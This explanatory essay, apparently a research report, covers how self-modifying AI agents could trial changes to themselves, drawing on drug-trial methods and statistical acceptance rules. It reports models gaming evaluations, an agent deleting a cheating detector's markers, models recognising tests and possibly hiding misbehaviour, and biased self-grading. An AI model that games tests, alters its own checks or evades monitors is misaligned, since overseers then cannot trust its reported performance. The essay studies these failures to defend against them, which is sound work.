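| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure ignores that the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

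A self-modifying agent would face the same difficulty if a change made it cheat more, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did. Whether the modified version looked better or worse might depend only on the scoring rule. Choosing the rule beforehand would not make the score easier to interpret, so the agent should list cheating among the harms that can block a change.

A low rate of cheating is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, since that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in late 2026 the testing company Gray Swan recorded rates of test-gaming from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra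 to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 0.8% alone can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest, because it also shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

### What realistic tests and internal signals can recover

Medical researchers generally can't enrol patients in a drug trial without telling them, but a developer can put unannounced test tasks among an agent's ordinary work. If the agent can't tell which tasks are tests, it should behave the same way in them as it does in use.

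Tests that realistic are hard to make and harder to keep realistic. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in December 2026 that models can notice a simulation even when it starts from real, anonymised conversations, because simulated tool replies may contain inconsistencies. A setting that seems real to one generation of models may also seem artificial to the next. Records of actual use avoid this problem, as the much lower rate of suspicion in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases shows. But any harm found in those records has already happened.

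OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish tasks and made up records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a harm exists but not how often it occurs, because the agents search for failures instead of sampling tasks at random.

Signals inside a model can reveal that it knows it is being tested even when it never writes this down, as they did for Mythos Preview. Researchers can suppress those signals and see how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly and the effect elsewhere was limited, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This is some evidence that the model's good results did not depend mostly on knowing it was being tested, but it covers only one model, and Anthropic ran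 the test itself. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness, and that its judges are mostly from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Researchers testing a self-modification could suppress the signals of test awareness in both the current and modified versions. If the modified version deletes fewer files than the current one in ordinary tests, but just as many under suppression, the change has probably improved only the agent's ability to recognize tests. This method should work best for changes to instructions, tools or memory. Those changes leave the model's weights alone, so a signal identified in the current version should mean much the same in the modified one. A change to the weights could alter the signal itself, and researchers would have to identify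 it again before comparing the two versions.

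## Can an agent judge a change to its own judgement?

Someone has to interpret a trial's results. Some changes to an agent affect both how it does work and how it assesses it. A new checklist for reviewing code does this, and retrained weights may too. If the agent uses its altered judgement to decide whether to keep the change, its approval is very weak evidence that the change is an improvement.

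### What separate roles prevent

An agent that writes a change, applies it to itself, tests it and adopts it is sponsor, investigator, subject and regulator at once.

Separating the regulator from the sponsor prevents a party with a stake in approval, such as Merck after VIGOR or an agent that has just written the change, from making the decision.

Separating the investigators from the sponsor protects the measurements, because repeatedly deciding in the drug's favour about which chest pains were heart attacks can hide a harm. An agent makes similar decisions when it marks its own tests.

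Separating the subject from the sponsor protects the subject, who can refuse to take part. When an agent tests a change on real work, the people at risk are usually its users, who may not know about the trial.

The investigator also does not take the drug, which matters most for drugs that act on the mind. An agent can preserve this separation by having an unchanged copy of itself, rather than the modified version, mark the results.

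### People judging drugs that affect their own minds

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake and working for 64 hours and gave them 300 mg of modafinil (a drug that promotes wakefulness), 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo. The study compared participants' estimates of their performance on visual judgement and mental addition with their actual performance. People on the placebo got worse at the tasks as they tired, but still judged their performance accurately. People on amphetamine also judged theirs accurately. People on modafinil overestimated theirs, especially two to four hours after a dose.

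*Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) probably describes the same experiment, since the drugs, doses and hours match. Both drugs improved reaction time, reasoning and short-term memory in its 41 military subjects compared with placebo. If it was the same experiment, modafinil made people better at their work but worse at judging it, and a test of skill alone would have shown only the improvement.

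The effect seems to depend on the person's state. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, gave about the same dose to 18 rested adults in a double-blind comparison with placebo. The participants' confidence in individual answers was accurate. They tended to overrate their performance on whole tasks, but not to a statistically significant degree, and 18 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

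*Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2012) tested whether Adderall, which some students take to study, improves healthy people's thinking. Each of 46 adults took 20 mg of the drug in some sessions and an identical-looking placebo in others, without knowing which was which. The drug produced no overall gain across 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity and reasoning.

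The participants also rated how much the capsule had affected their performance, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 an extreme improvement. The average was 55.18 on the drug and 50.25 on placebo, a small difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05). People's perceived gains had almost no correlation with their measured gains across 11 of the measures (−0.06).

*Cognitive Enhancement With Stimulants*, Ilieva's thesis, however, pooled 47 double-blind experiments and found that stimulants do have small real effects, which a trial of 46 people could easily miss. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela, Bueno and colleagues, 2016) found that 36 young adults given a different stimulant did no better on any test, though they reported greater wellbeing at the highest dose. Ilieva and colleagues quote a 1947 report of the same pattern in British servicemen,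 which said that someone on amphetamine "usually judges the effects more favorably than the experimenter".

Some of a drug's perceived benefit may come from expectation, because people can often tell that they have taken something. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, subjects correctly named their capsule slightly more than half the time, when guessing among the three options would give about a third. An agent that reads its own change log knows what was changed, so expectation may also affect how it judges the change.

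These studies are small and disagree about which drugs distort self-assessment. They agree that a person's own report is a poor substitute for a measurement, which the researchers could show only because they scored the tasks independently.

An agent's trial can measure self-assessment in the same way. Suppose the current version fails 32 of 100 tasks and warns its user about 26 of them, leaving 6 failures unnoticed. The modified version fails only 25 but warns about 10, leaving 15 unnoticed. It completes more tasks, but its users will receive more than twice as many unnoticed failures.

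### Language models grading their own work

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every model did this, even those whose answers were among the weakest.

Other methods give less uniform results. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed almost no bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing in the data it analysed. It also cites evidence that when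 a question has a checkable answer, strong models often prefer their own answer because it is right.

Self-preference bias varies with the model, the task and the way researchers measure it. An agent can't assume it is unbiased, or know which way its bias runs without checking. Marking to written criteria doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference when judges used them.

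The two versions of an agent are also closely related. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, across 7,489 decisions. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, found only a small effect after controlling for quality, mostly in Google's judge. But it measured each of three judges against the other two, so it could not detect a bias that all three shared. Similarly, if an agent's two versions only checked each other, they could not detect a bias they shared.

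Still, comparing their gradings is useful. Both versions can grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which.

| Current version prefers | Modified version prefers | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The modified version's answers | The modified version's answers | Some evidence for the change, unless the two share a bias |
| The current version's answers | The current version's answers | Keep the current version |
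| The current version's answers | The modified version's answers | Each may favour its own style, so the gradings settle nothing |
| The modified version's answers | The current version's answers | Each may be too hard on itself, so the gradings settle nothing |

In the last two cases, the agent needs tasks with independently known answers.

A model can also rate the same work differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the work made little difference.

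Khullar and colleagues found that models were worse at detecting faults in code when they rated it in the conversation where it was written. They measured the chance that a correct piece of code received a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 would be guessing. It was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn of the same conversation and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings of faulty code rose more than ratings of correct code when the model stayed in the same conversation. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

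An agent should therefore always review its changes in a new conversation, which takes almost no extra resources. The bias was also much weaker when the models rated work by other models or by people, so a reviewer that catches other people's mistakes in a standard test may still miss its own.

### The modified version as judge

A new conversation doesn't help if the change has altered the reviewer. Suppose an agent edits its instructions so that it treats any program that runs without an error message as correct. The modified version will report that its programs are fine because they run, and by its new standard it will be right.

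An agent's approval of a change to its own judgement is weak evidence that the change was an improvement, because a damaged agent would probably approve too. Suppose a change is equally likely to have improved or damaged the agent's judgement. An improved agent approves of the change 95% of the time, and a damaged one, which can't see the damage, approves 90% of the time. The chance that an approved change was an improvement is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, compared with 50% before the agent approved it.

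An objection from the modified version is more informative than its approval. With the same numbers, if the modified version wants to undo the change, the chance that the change did damage rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%. So the agent should ask the modified version what has gone wrong, and give its approval almost no weight.

### The current version as judge

An agent's current version still has the standards that a change might corrupt, and the Gödel machine relies on this. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible future. That value is usually the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. Part of the program searches for proofs about possible rewrites of its code.

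The machine adopts a rewrite only when it has proved that

*u*(switch now) > *u*(don't switch now),

where *u* is the current utility function. The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, so a rewrite has to beat waiting for a better one. The left-hand side includes everything the rewritten machine will do later, including its own further rewrites. The machine may therefore replace even its proof searcher, provided the old searcher has proved that this is worthwhile.

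The machine can also change its goals, but only if the new goals are provably better according to the old ones. Suppose an agent's goal is to fix bugs, and it considers adopting the goal of getting high test scores. It expects to fix 50 bugs a week if it keeps the old goal and 40 if it switches, because it would spend some of its time raising scores. Switching is worse according to the old goal, so the agent refuses. If it did switch, it would judge the results by test scores and probably think it had made a good choice.

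An agent that relies on tests can use this rule without proofs. It should score both versions of itself by the goal it had before the change, no matter how sensible the new goal seems.

Under this rule, the machine judges each change by its old goal, so a machine that starts with a bad goal will also reject corrections to it. The rule also doesn't protect the machine's judgement for its own sake. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine would get the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, and might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

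The machine also has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, even if it is one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and in practice a machine would usually run out of time long before it reached that limit. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. But doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Trials let people adopt things they can't explain, because they can observe what happens.

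This also helps the current version judge a more able successor. If the modified version repairs a program by a method the current version can't follow, the current version can still run the program and see whether it works. It has more trouble when checking the work is as hard as doing it, as with legal advice or a plan for the next five years. It might then reject good work it doesn't understand, or accept bad work because the explanation sounds convincing.

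### A fixed test that neither version can alter

A fixed test does not depend on the judgement of the modified version, whose standards have changed, or of the current version, which has difficulty following its successor. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence that the modified version scores higher on a stated measure. Its design separates three roles, much as a drug trial does. A proposer suggests a change, an evaluator compares the two versions, and a gate adopts the change only if the evidence is strong enough.

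The agent may change its model, its training procedure or the code it uses for tasks. It may not change what Wu and colleagues call the protected verification layer, which contains:

- the evaluator
- access to the data that confirm a result
- the code that carries out the statistical test
- the record of how much of the error budget (the total allowed chance of wrongly accepting a change) earlier tests have used

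Each item prevents a form of cheating. An agent that could read the confirmation tasks could prepare for them, and one that could reset the error budget could keep testing a useless change until it passed by chance.

The protected layer has to include everything the verdict depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine describes an experiment that hid the detector from the agent but left the detector's markers where the agent could delete them. A similar problem occurs if the evaluator uses the agent's own model to grade answers, because retraining the model then changes the grader without changing any file in the protected layer. A saved copy of the old model should do the grading instead.

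Even a protected test misses changes it doesn't measure. One that counts solved tasks and deleted files won't detect that the modified version has started to flatter its users. A test can also become too easy to show improvement. If the current version solves 98 of 100 tasks, a successor can solve at most two more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that carefully controlling the error budget can't fix a badly chosen objective or contaminated data.

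A sensible acceptance rule would require a change to pass the fixed test. It would also have the current version, in a new conversation, read the change and the logs for harms the test doesn't count. Either check could block the change, and an objection from the modified version should at least delay it.

### Why replacing the verifier needs its own justification

An agent may have good reason to change the protected layer, for example if its grader marks correct answers as wrong. But Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any such change, because approval under the old rule does not authorise a new rule.

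Suppose the agent proposes a more lenient grader. The old grader marks 60 of the agent's 100 answers correct, and the new one marks 75 correct. The higher score doesn't show that the agent has improved, because the answers are the same. The old grader's lower score doesn't show that the new grader is worse, either. The graders disagree about 15 answers, and their scores can't show which grader is right about them.

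The Gödel machine could in theory judge a change to its own judgement, because its proof has to cover all the consequences of a rewrite, including the later changes that a new proof searcher would let through. A statistical test covers much less. It can show that a modified version solves more tasks of a certain kind, but a new grader solves no tasks itself. The grader affects which later changes pass, so a bad one can do more damage than an ordinary bad change.

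Comparing the graders requires cases whose answers came from neither of them. Suppose people have carefully checked 200 programs. The old grader judges 170 of them correctly and the new one 185. Only the new grader is right on 20 programs, and only the old one is right on five. If the graders were equally good, the new one would be right on at least 20 of those 25 programs about once in 500 trials.

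Even then, the total may not reflect the errors that matter most. If the old grader caught five dangerous programs and the new one passes all five, the 20 extra correct verdicts might not justify the change. Someone has to decide how many good programs the agent may wrongly reject to stop one dangerous program. The agent shouldn't make that decision with the grader it wants to install, but the developer or an outside regulator could make it.

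## What happens when one change is built on another?

A drug's molecule doesn't change while the drug is on sale, so the trials that led to its approval still apply to it. An agent that modifies itself may adopt one change on Monday and another on Tuesday, and Tuesday's trial compares the new version only with Monday's. After twenty changes, no trial has compared the agent with the version that people first tested. It may have lost a little skill at many of the steps, and some changes may have passed their trials by luck.

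### Small losses that add up

When a good treatment exists, it is usually unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug may not need to work better, because it may be cheaper or have milder side effects. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new version is worse than a reference by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the old drug cures 80% of patients, the data must rule out the possibility that the new drug's cure rate is below about 75%.

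An agent could use the same test for a change that halves the cost of each task. But suppose the margin is 1 point and the agent adopts twenty changes, each of which makes it 0.8 points worse than the version before. Every change is within the margin, yet the agent ends up 16 points worse. This gradual decline is called bio-creep.

A change that loses 0.8 points would usually fail a well-run trial. If the trial has 5,000 tasks, the two versions get different results on a tenth of them, and the error rate is the usual 5%, the change passes only if its measured loss is below about 0.26 points. This happens about one time in nine. But a change that loses 0.2 points passes more than half the time, and twenty such changes lose 4 points in total. An agent can also propose far more changes than it adopts, so losses from even unlikely passes add up.

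An agent can easily detect the decline by comparing its latest version with a saved copy of the original. The total loss of 16 points would show up in fewer than 100 tasks, whereas the agent would need about 10,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing a single loss of 0.8 points. Doctors can rarely make this kind of comparison, because it would mean giving some patients an abandoned treatment or none at all.

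### Which earlier version should a change be tested against?

Suppose an agent originally solved 60% of its tasks and now solves 75%, and a change can pass if it scores no more than 1 point below the version it is tested against. If the agent tests changes only against the original version, a change that cuts its score to 59.5% can pass. If it tests only against the latest version, its score can drop a little with each change, to 74.2%, then 73.4%, and so on. If it tests against every version it has adopted, its score can't fall much below 74%, because the version that solved 75% stays in the comparison.

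In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this choice for programs that help doctors diagnose disease. The FDA had approved such programs only on condition that they did not change afterwards, but it was considering letting companies update them under a plan agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues looked for a rule that could approve or reject each update automatically.

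They judged a program by its sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was non-inferior on both and better on at least one. Bio-creep can still happen under this rule. With a margin of 5 points, one update might lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 of specificity, and the next might gain 1.25 points of sensitivity and lose 2.5 of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they leave the program 1.25 points worse on both.

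The study simulated six policies and ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, a company made proposals that alternated in this way for 200 rounds. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In the third, every proposal raised both measures by 4 points over the latest approved version. The table gives the results for sensitivity, and those for specificity were almost the same.

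| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Decline and improvement: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Accept every update | Program becomes useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against all approved versions, limit the number of errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
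| Test against all approved versions, limit the ratio of errors to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Testing against the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points over about nine adopted updates in the first simulation. Testing against the original prevented this loss, but in the second simulation it let through about 42 updates, many of which undid improvements the program had already made. Testing against all approved versions avoided both problems, but the program adopted large improvements more slowly.

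Bio-creep is not inevitable, since testing against the latest version did best in the second simulation. It was severe only when Feng and colleagues designed the proposals to cause it. An agent could produce similar proposals without intending to, for example by repeatedly simplifying itself to save money. The agent also sees the results of its earlier trials, so it may learn which small losses tend to pass.

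Both strict policies count bad approvals over the most recent 15 rounds. A bad approval is the adoption of an update that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in those rounds below 0.2. The other divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, so a company that makes real improvements is allowed more bad approvals. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could easily accumulate approvals by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

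The strict policies test a proposal against the oldest approved version first, then against newer ones in order, and stop at the first failure. They don't need to correct for the number of comparisons, because a bad update can be approved only if it passes, by luck, the first comparison it should fail.

### When conditions change

These results assume that the patients stay similar from one round to the next. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues made the programs' accuracy rise and fall over time. Every proposal was worse than the approved version on average but better at certain moments. The policy that limits the number of errors adopted an average of about 0.8 updates per run, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. An agent would have the same problem if it tested a change during a month of simple requests and then kept it through a month of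 hard ones.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for conditions that change gradually. It starts with many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. The program can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change by no more than a set amount per round, the method keeps the average loss over the whole run below that penalty plus a small margin. In Feng's simulations, it learned to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable and to decline more often when they weren't.

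An agent could decline a task by passing it to a person. Suppose a failed task counts as a loss of 1, passing one on counts as a loss of 0.2, and the margin is 0.05. The method then guarantees an average loss of at most 0.25. But an agent that originally failed 10% of its tasks could more than double its average loss without breaking that guarantee, so it would still need to be compared with the original. The method also needs the correct answer for every case it learns from, which an agent often doesn't have for real work.

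### How luck lets useless changes through

If an agent tests 100 worthless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, it adopts five on average and has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of adopting at least one.

Many self-improving systems use a looser rule and keep any change that raises their score on a small, fixed set of tasks. ZayxShawn tested edits to an agent's instructions, and in one setting the agent's answers varied between runs and no large improvement was available. Agents that kept every edit with a higher score adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Depending on the model, 72 to 100% of those edits brought no gain on fresh problems, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse. Agents that used a statistical test adopted fewer than one edit per run. These averages come from only three runs, but the gap in the number of edits is too large to be due to chance.

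A bigger test set doesn't solve the problem. Four times as many tasks only halve the noise in a score, and if an agent keeps proposing changes, another one will eventually score well by chance.

### An error budget

An agent can limit this danger with an error budget that covers all its tests. If the agent knows it will run exactly 100 tests, it can divide a 5% budget equally and allow each test an error of 0.05%. An agent that will go on testing indefinitely needs shares that shrink quickly enough to stay within the total. One choice is to give test number k an error rate of

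0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The kth share equals 0.05/k − 0.05/(k + 1), so when the shares are added, all but the first and last terms cancel. The first 100 shares add up to 0.05 − 0.05/101, or about 4.95%, and the total never reaches 5%. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests are related.

The budget works well with ZayxShawn's betting test, in which a stake that starts at 1 grows or shrinks with each task where the two versions differ. If the modified version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the average stake can't rise above 1. At most one test in 20 can then reach a stake of 20, because a larger share would push the average above 1. For an error rate of 2.5%, the agent waits until the stake reaches 40.

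This is true however often the agent checks the stake, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. With an ordinary test, if researchers look at the data five times during a trial and stop at the first significant result, their 5% error rate rises to about 14%. In ZayxShawn's experiments, early stopping used about 18% fewer evaluations than scoring every edit on the full set.

The table combines the two methods for an agent that bets half its stake each time.

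| Test number | Error allowed | Stake needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 20,020,000 | 42 |

The required stake grows very large, but the number of wins needed to reach it grows slowly because each win multiplies the stake. An obvious improvement can therefore still pass the thousandth test.

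Modest improvements are affected more. Suppose the modified version wins on 60% of the tasks where the versions differ. An agent that bets half its stake on each of these tasks would usually see the stake shrink, because a win followed by a loss leaves only three-quarters of it. If the agent bets a fifth, the stake typically grows by about 2% per differing task. The change would then need about 180 of these tasks to pass if it were the first one tested, and about 600 if it were the hundredth. If the versions differ on only a tenth of all tasks, the trial would need 1,800 tasks in the first case and 6,000 in the second. An agent whose trials always have 2,000 tasks would accept many such changes early on and reject nearly all of them later.

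### What the budget costs in practice

Wu and colleagues studied this in simulations of their Statistical Gödel Machine. A simulated agent received 40 proposals in a row, some helpful, some useless and some harmful, and tested the promising ones on up to 512 noisy observations each. In about 0.2% of 2,000 runs per setting, an agent with the shrinking error budget adopted at least one change that brought no gain. The rate was 3.4 to 4.0% for an agent that allowed every test a 5% error rate.

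When the helpful changes were small, though, the agent with the budget adopted only 0.3 of them per run, compared with 1.3 for the other agent. About 18 of the 40 proposals would have helped, so both agents missed most of the improvements. Almost all the errors the budget prevented were useless but harmless changes. Under either rule, the agent adopted harmful changes in at most one run in 2,000.

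Part of the loss came from the size of the trials. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a change that wins 55% of the time and loses 45%. It was 29% with a 5% error rate and under 5% if the change was the tenth one tested under the budget. Even the best possible test with 512 observations would have had only a 15% chance of accepting the tenth change, so the agent would have needed more data.

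Another test of the method used a real program that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The system trained three copies with different settings, picked the one that did best on a development set and compared it with the current version on 25,000 photographs drawn at random from a separate pool. The new copy was right and the old one wrong on 3,941 of them, and the reverse happened on 954, so the system adopted the new copy. It then trained three more copies from that version. The best of these scored 0.43 points higher than the current version in development, but on 25,000 photographs it was right where the current version was wrong 401 times and wrong where the current version was right 405 times, so the system rejected it. On photographs kept aside until the end, the rejected copy was only 0.04 points better than the current version, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy. This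 was a single run with two decisions, too few to show how often the method makes mistakes.

The shrinking budget can also eventually stop the agent from changing. Wu and colleagues proved that if each test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose observations, an agent with this kind of budget will make only a finite number of changes in its lifetime, even if useful proposals never run out. Feng and colleagues had met the same problem in their policies, which is why their error limits cover only recent rounds. They concluded that their strict policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested, as a possible solution, that human experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic rule make decisions in between.

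### Allowing some mistakes

A less strict approach limits the share of adopted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of ever adopting one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents such a rule, called TRUST. It defines a bad change as one that loses more than a set margin, and it keeps the expected share of these among adopted changes below a limit, which was 30% in the main experiments.

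The rule uses up its error budget more slowly once the agent has accepted some changes. With a 30% budget over 30 rounds, the first test is allowed an error rate of 1%. After four accepted changes, a test can be allowed 5% and use the same amount of budget, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of the accepted changes. A language model also reads each proposal and gives promising ones more of the budget. If it judges badly, the agent misses some improvements, but the limit on mistakes still holds.

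Gao and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on agents that edited their own reasoning steps, memory and workflow. They used three sets of tasks (two on reading and one on programming) and two language models, with 30 rounds and five runs for each combination. The figures are averages over the six combinations.

| Acceptance rule | Gain in test score, points | Share of useful changes adopted | Share of adopted changes that brought no gain | Largest fall during a run, points |
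|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 51% | 46% | 5.0 |
| ZayxShawn's betting test | 22.4 | 8% | 1% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 14% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, one version | 2.8 | 0.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, another version | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Adopting every change that raised the score produced almost as large a gain as TRUST, although nearly half of the adopted changes didn't help. On this evidence, someone who cares only about the final score has little reason to prefer a strict rule. But in a typical run the agent's score fell by 5 points at some stage, and users would have been working with the worse version then. That matters much more for an agent in daily use than for one still in the laboratory.

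The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all their runs, with much less data than in the photograph experiment. One test that Wu and colleagues describe accepts a change if its measured gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n), where n is the number of tasks and α is the error rate. Gao and colleagues had only 200 tasks for choosing between versions. Even with all 200 and an error rate of 2.5%, a change would need a measured gain of more than 19 points to pass. This result is a good argument against using so strict a rule with so few tasks, but it doesn't show that an error budget always stops progress.

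TRUST tests each change only against the latest version. With the 10-point margin it used, a series of changes that each lost 9 points would not count as mistakes under its guarantee. This didn't happen in the experiments, but an agent that uses TRUST should still compare itself with its original version from time to time.

The rule also reuses the same tasks in many rounds. An agent that learns from its results on those tasks can overfit them, which inflates its scores. TRUST corrects for this by raising the standard of evidence for reused tasks by an amount the user chooses. Without the correction, 23% of the changes adopted on one of the reading sets brought no gain. That share fell to 10% with a small correction and to zero with a larger one. Gao and colleagues say they don't know how to work out from the data how large the correction should be.

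### Agents that tested changes on the job

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system from JPMorgan Chase. The agent can adjust how often it follows each of several short strategy instructions and edit the surrounding software, such as its prompt and step limits, but the language model never changes. Each proposed change must pass a test that uses part of a fixed error budget, and the system records every decision so people can check it later. If the evidence is unclear, the agent keeps its current version.

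A change may also alter the situations in which the agent is later judged, so SEA subtracts a correction for this from the measured gain. For example, an agent that becomes bolder at editing code will face different problems from a timid one. Sengupta states that each statistical method is sound on its own, but that nobody has proved the combination safe for an agent that generates its own data.

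On 52 real programming tasks, the whole set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of four or five tasks could easily be luck. Sengupta left the test for edits to the agent's software out of these runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the test works.

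*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the staged trials of medicine. It describes an agent that worked on household tasks in a text simulation by day and tried to improve its own weights at night. One night the agent noticed that almost a third of its practice steps were wasted because it reasoned until it ran out of space and never chose an action. It found a pattern in its internal signals linked to this habit and edited one small part of its weights to weaken it.

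The agent then ran 13 paired tests against its unchanged self, using the same practice tasks and random settings for both. It was then allowed one confirmation test on 256 practice tasks that had been off limits all night. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 points there, so the agent kept the edit. The 13 tests served as phase II, where a researcher can try several versions, and the confirmation served as phase III, where the main comparison is fixed in advance.

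On tasks not used on any of the nights, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%. The agent kept only this one edit in four nights. On another night, it completed more tasks in its small tests after a change, but the increase wasn't confirmed on the reserved tasks and the agent withdrew the change. A smaller model made an edit without running any tests first, and the edit failed confirmation.

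The edit is a clear example of a weight change that held up on new tasks. But the agent never built a second successful change on the first, so the experiment didn't test whether such gains add up. The agent also had no error budget covering all its nights. If each confirmation had a 5% error rate, an agent that proposed a useless edit every night for a year would almost certainly adopt several.

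### What the guarantees assume

The rules limit different errors, and each limit depends on conditions that an agent in ordinary use may not meet.

| Rule | What it limits | Version used for comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' strict policies | Bad approvals in recent rounds | All approved versions | Conditions stay about the same |
| Feng's learning method | Average loss over the run | None in particular | Conditions change slowly, and correct answers are available |
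| ZayxShawn's betting test | Chance of wrongly adopting one particular change | Latest | A change that is no better wins at most half the tasks on which the versions differ |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of ever adopting a change that brings no gain | Latest | The measure of success stays fixed, and the data for each test are fresh |
| TRUST | Share of adopted changes that lose more than the margin | Latest | Reusing tasks inflates the scores by no more than the chosen correction |

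All of them also assume that the agent can't alter the test, and Wu and colleagues proposed the protected verification layer to prevent this. They also judge each version by an average. A change that makes an agent solve 2% more tasks but wipe a database once in 5,000 tasks improves the average and passes. The agent needs a separate count of serious harms, with a limit on that count, as in a drug trial.

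Most of the experiments tested edits to instructions, tools or workflow. Fan and colleagues' agent edited its weights, and Wu and colleagues tested new versions of an image classifier, but neither study changed the system's goal. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee that each change is an improvement means little if the definition of improvement also changes.

An agent's goals could creep in the same way as its skills. Suppose an agent starts with the goal of fixing the bugs in a program. It changes this to fixing the bugs that users report, and then to closing users' bug reports. Each goal is nearly the same as the one before, so each change looks harmless, but the agent can meet the third goal by closing reports without fixing anything. The agent should therefore judge every change of goal by the original goal, which people checked.

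### Changes that interact

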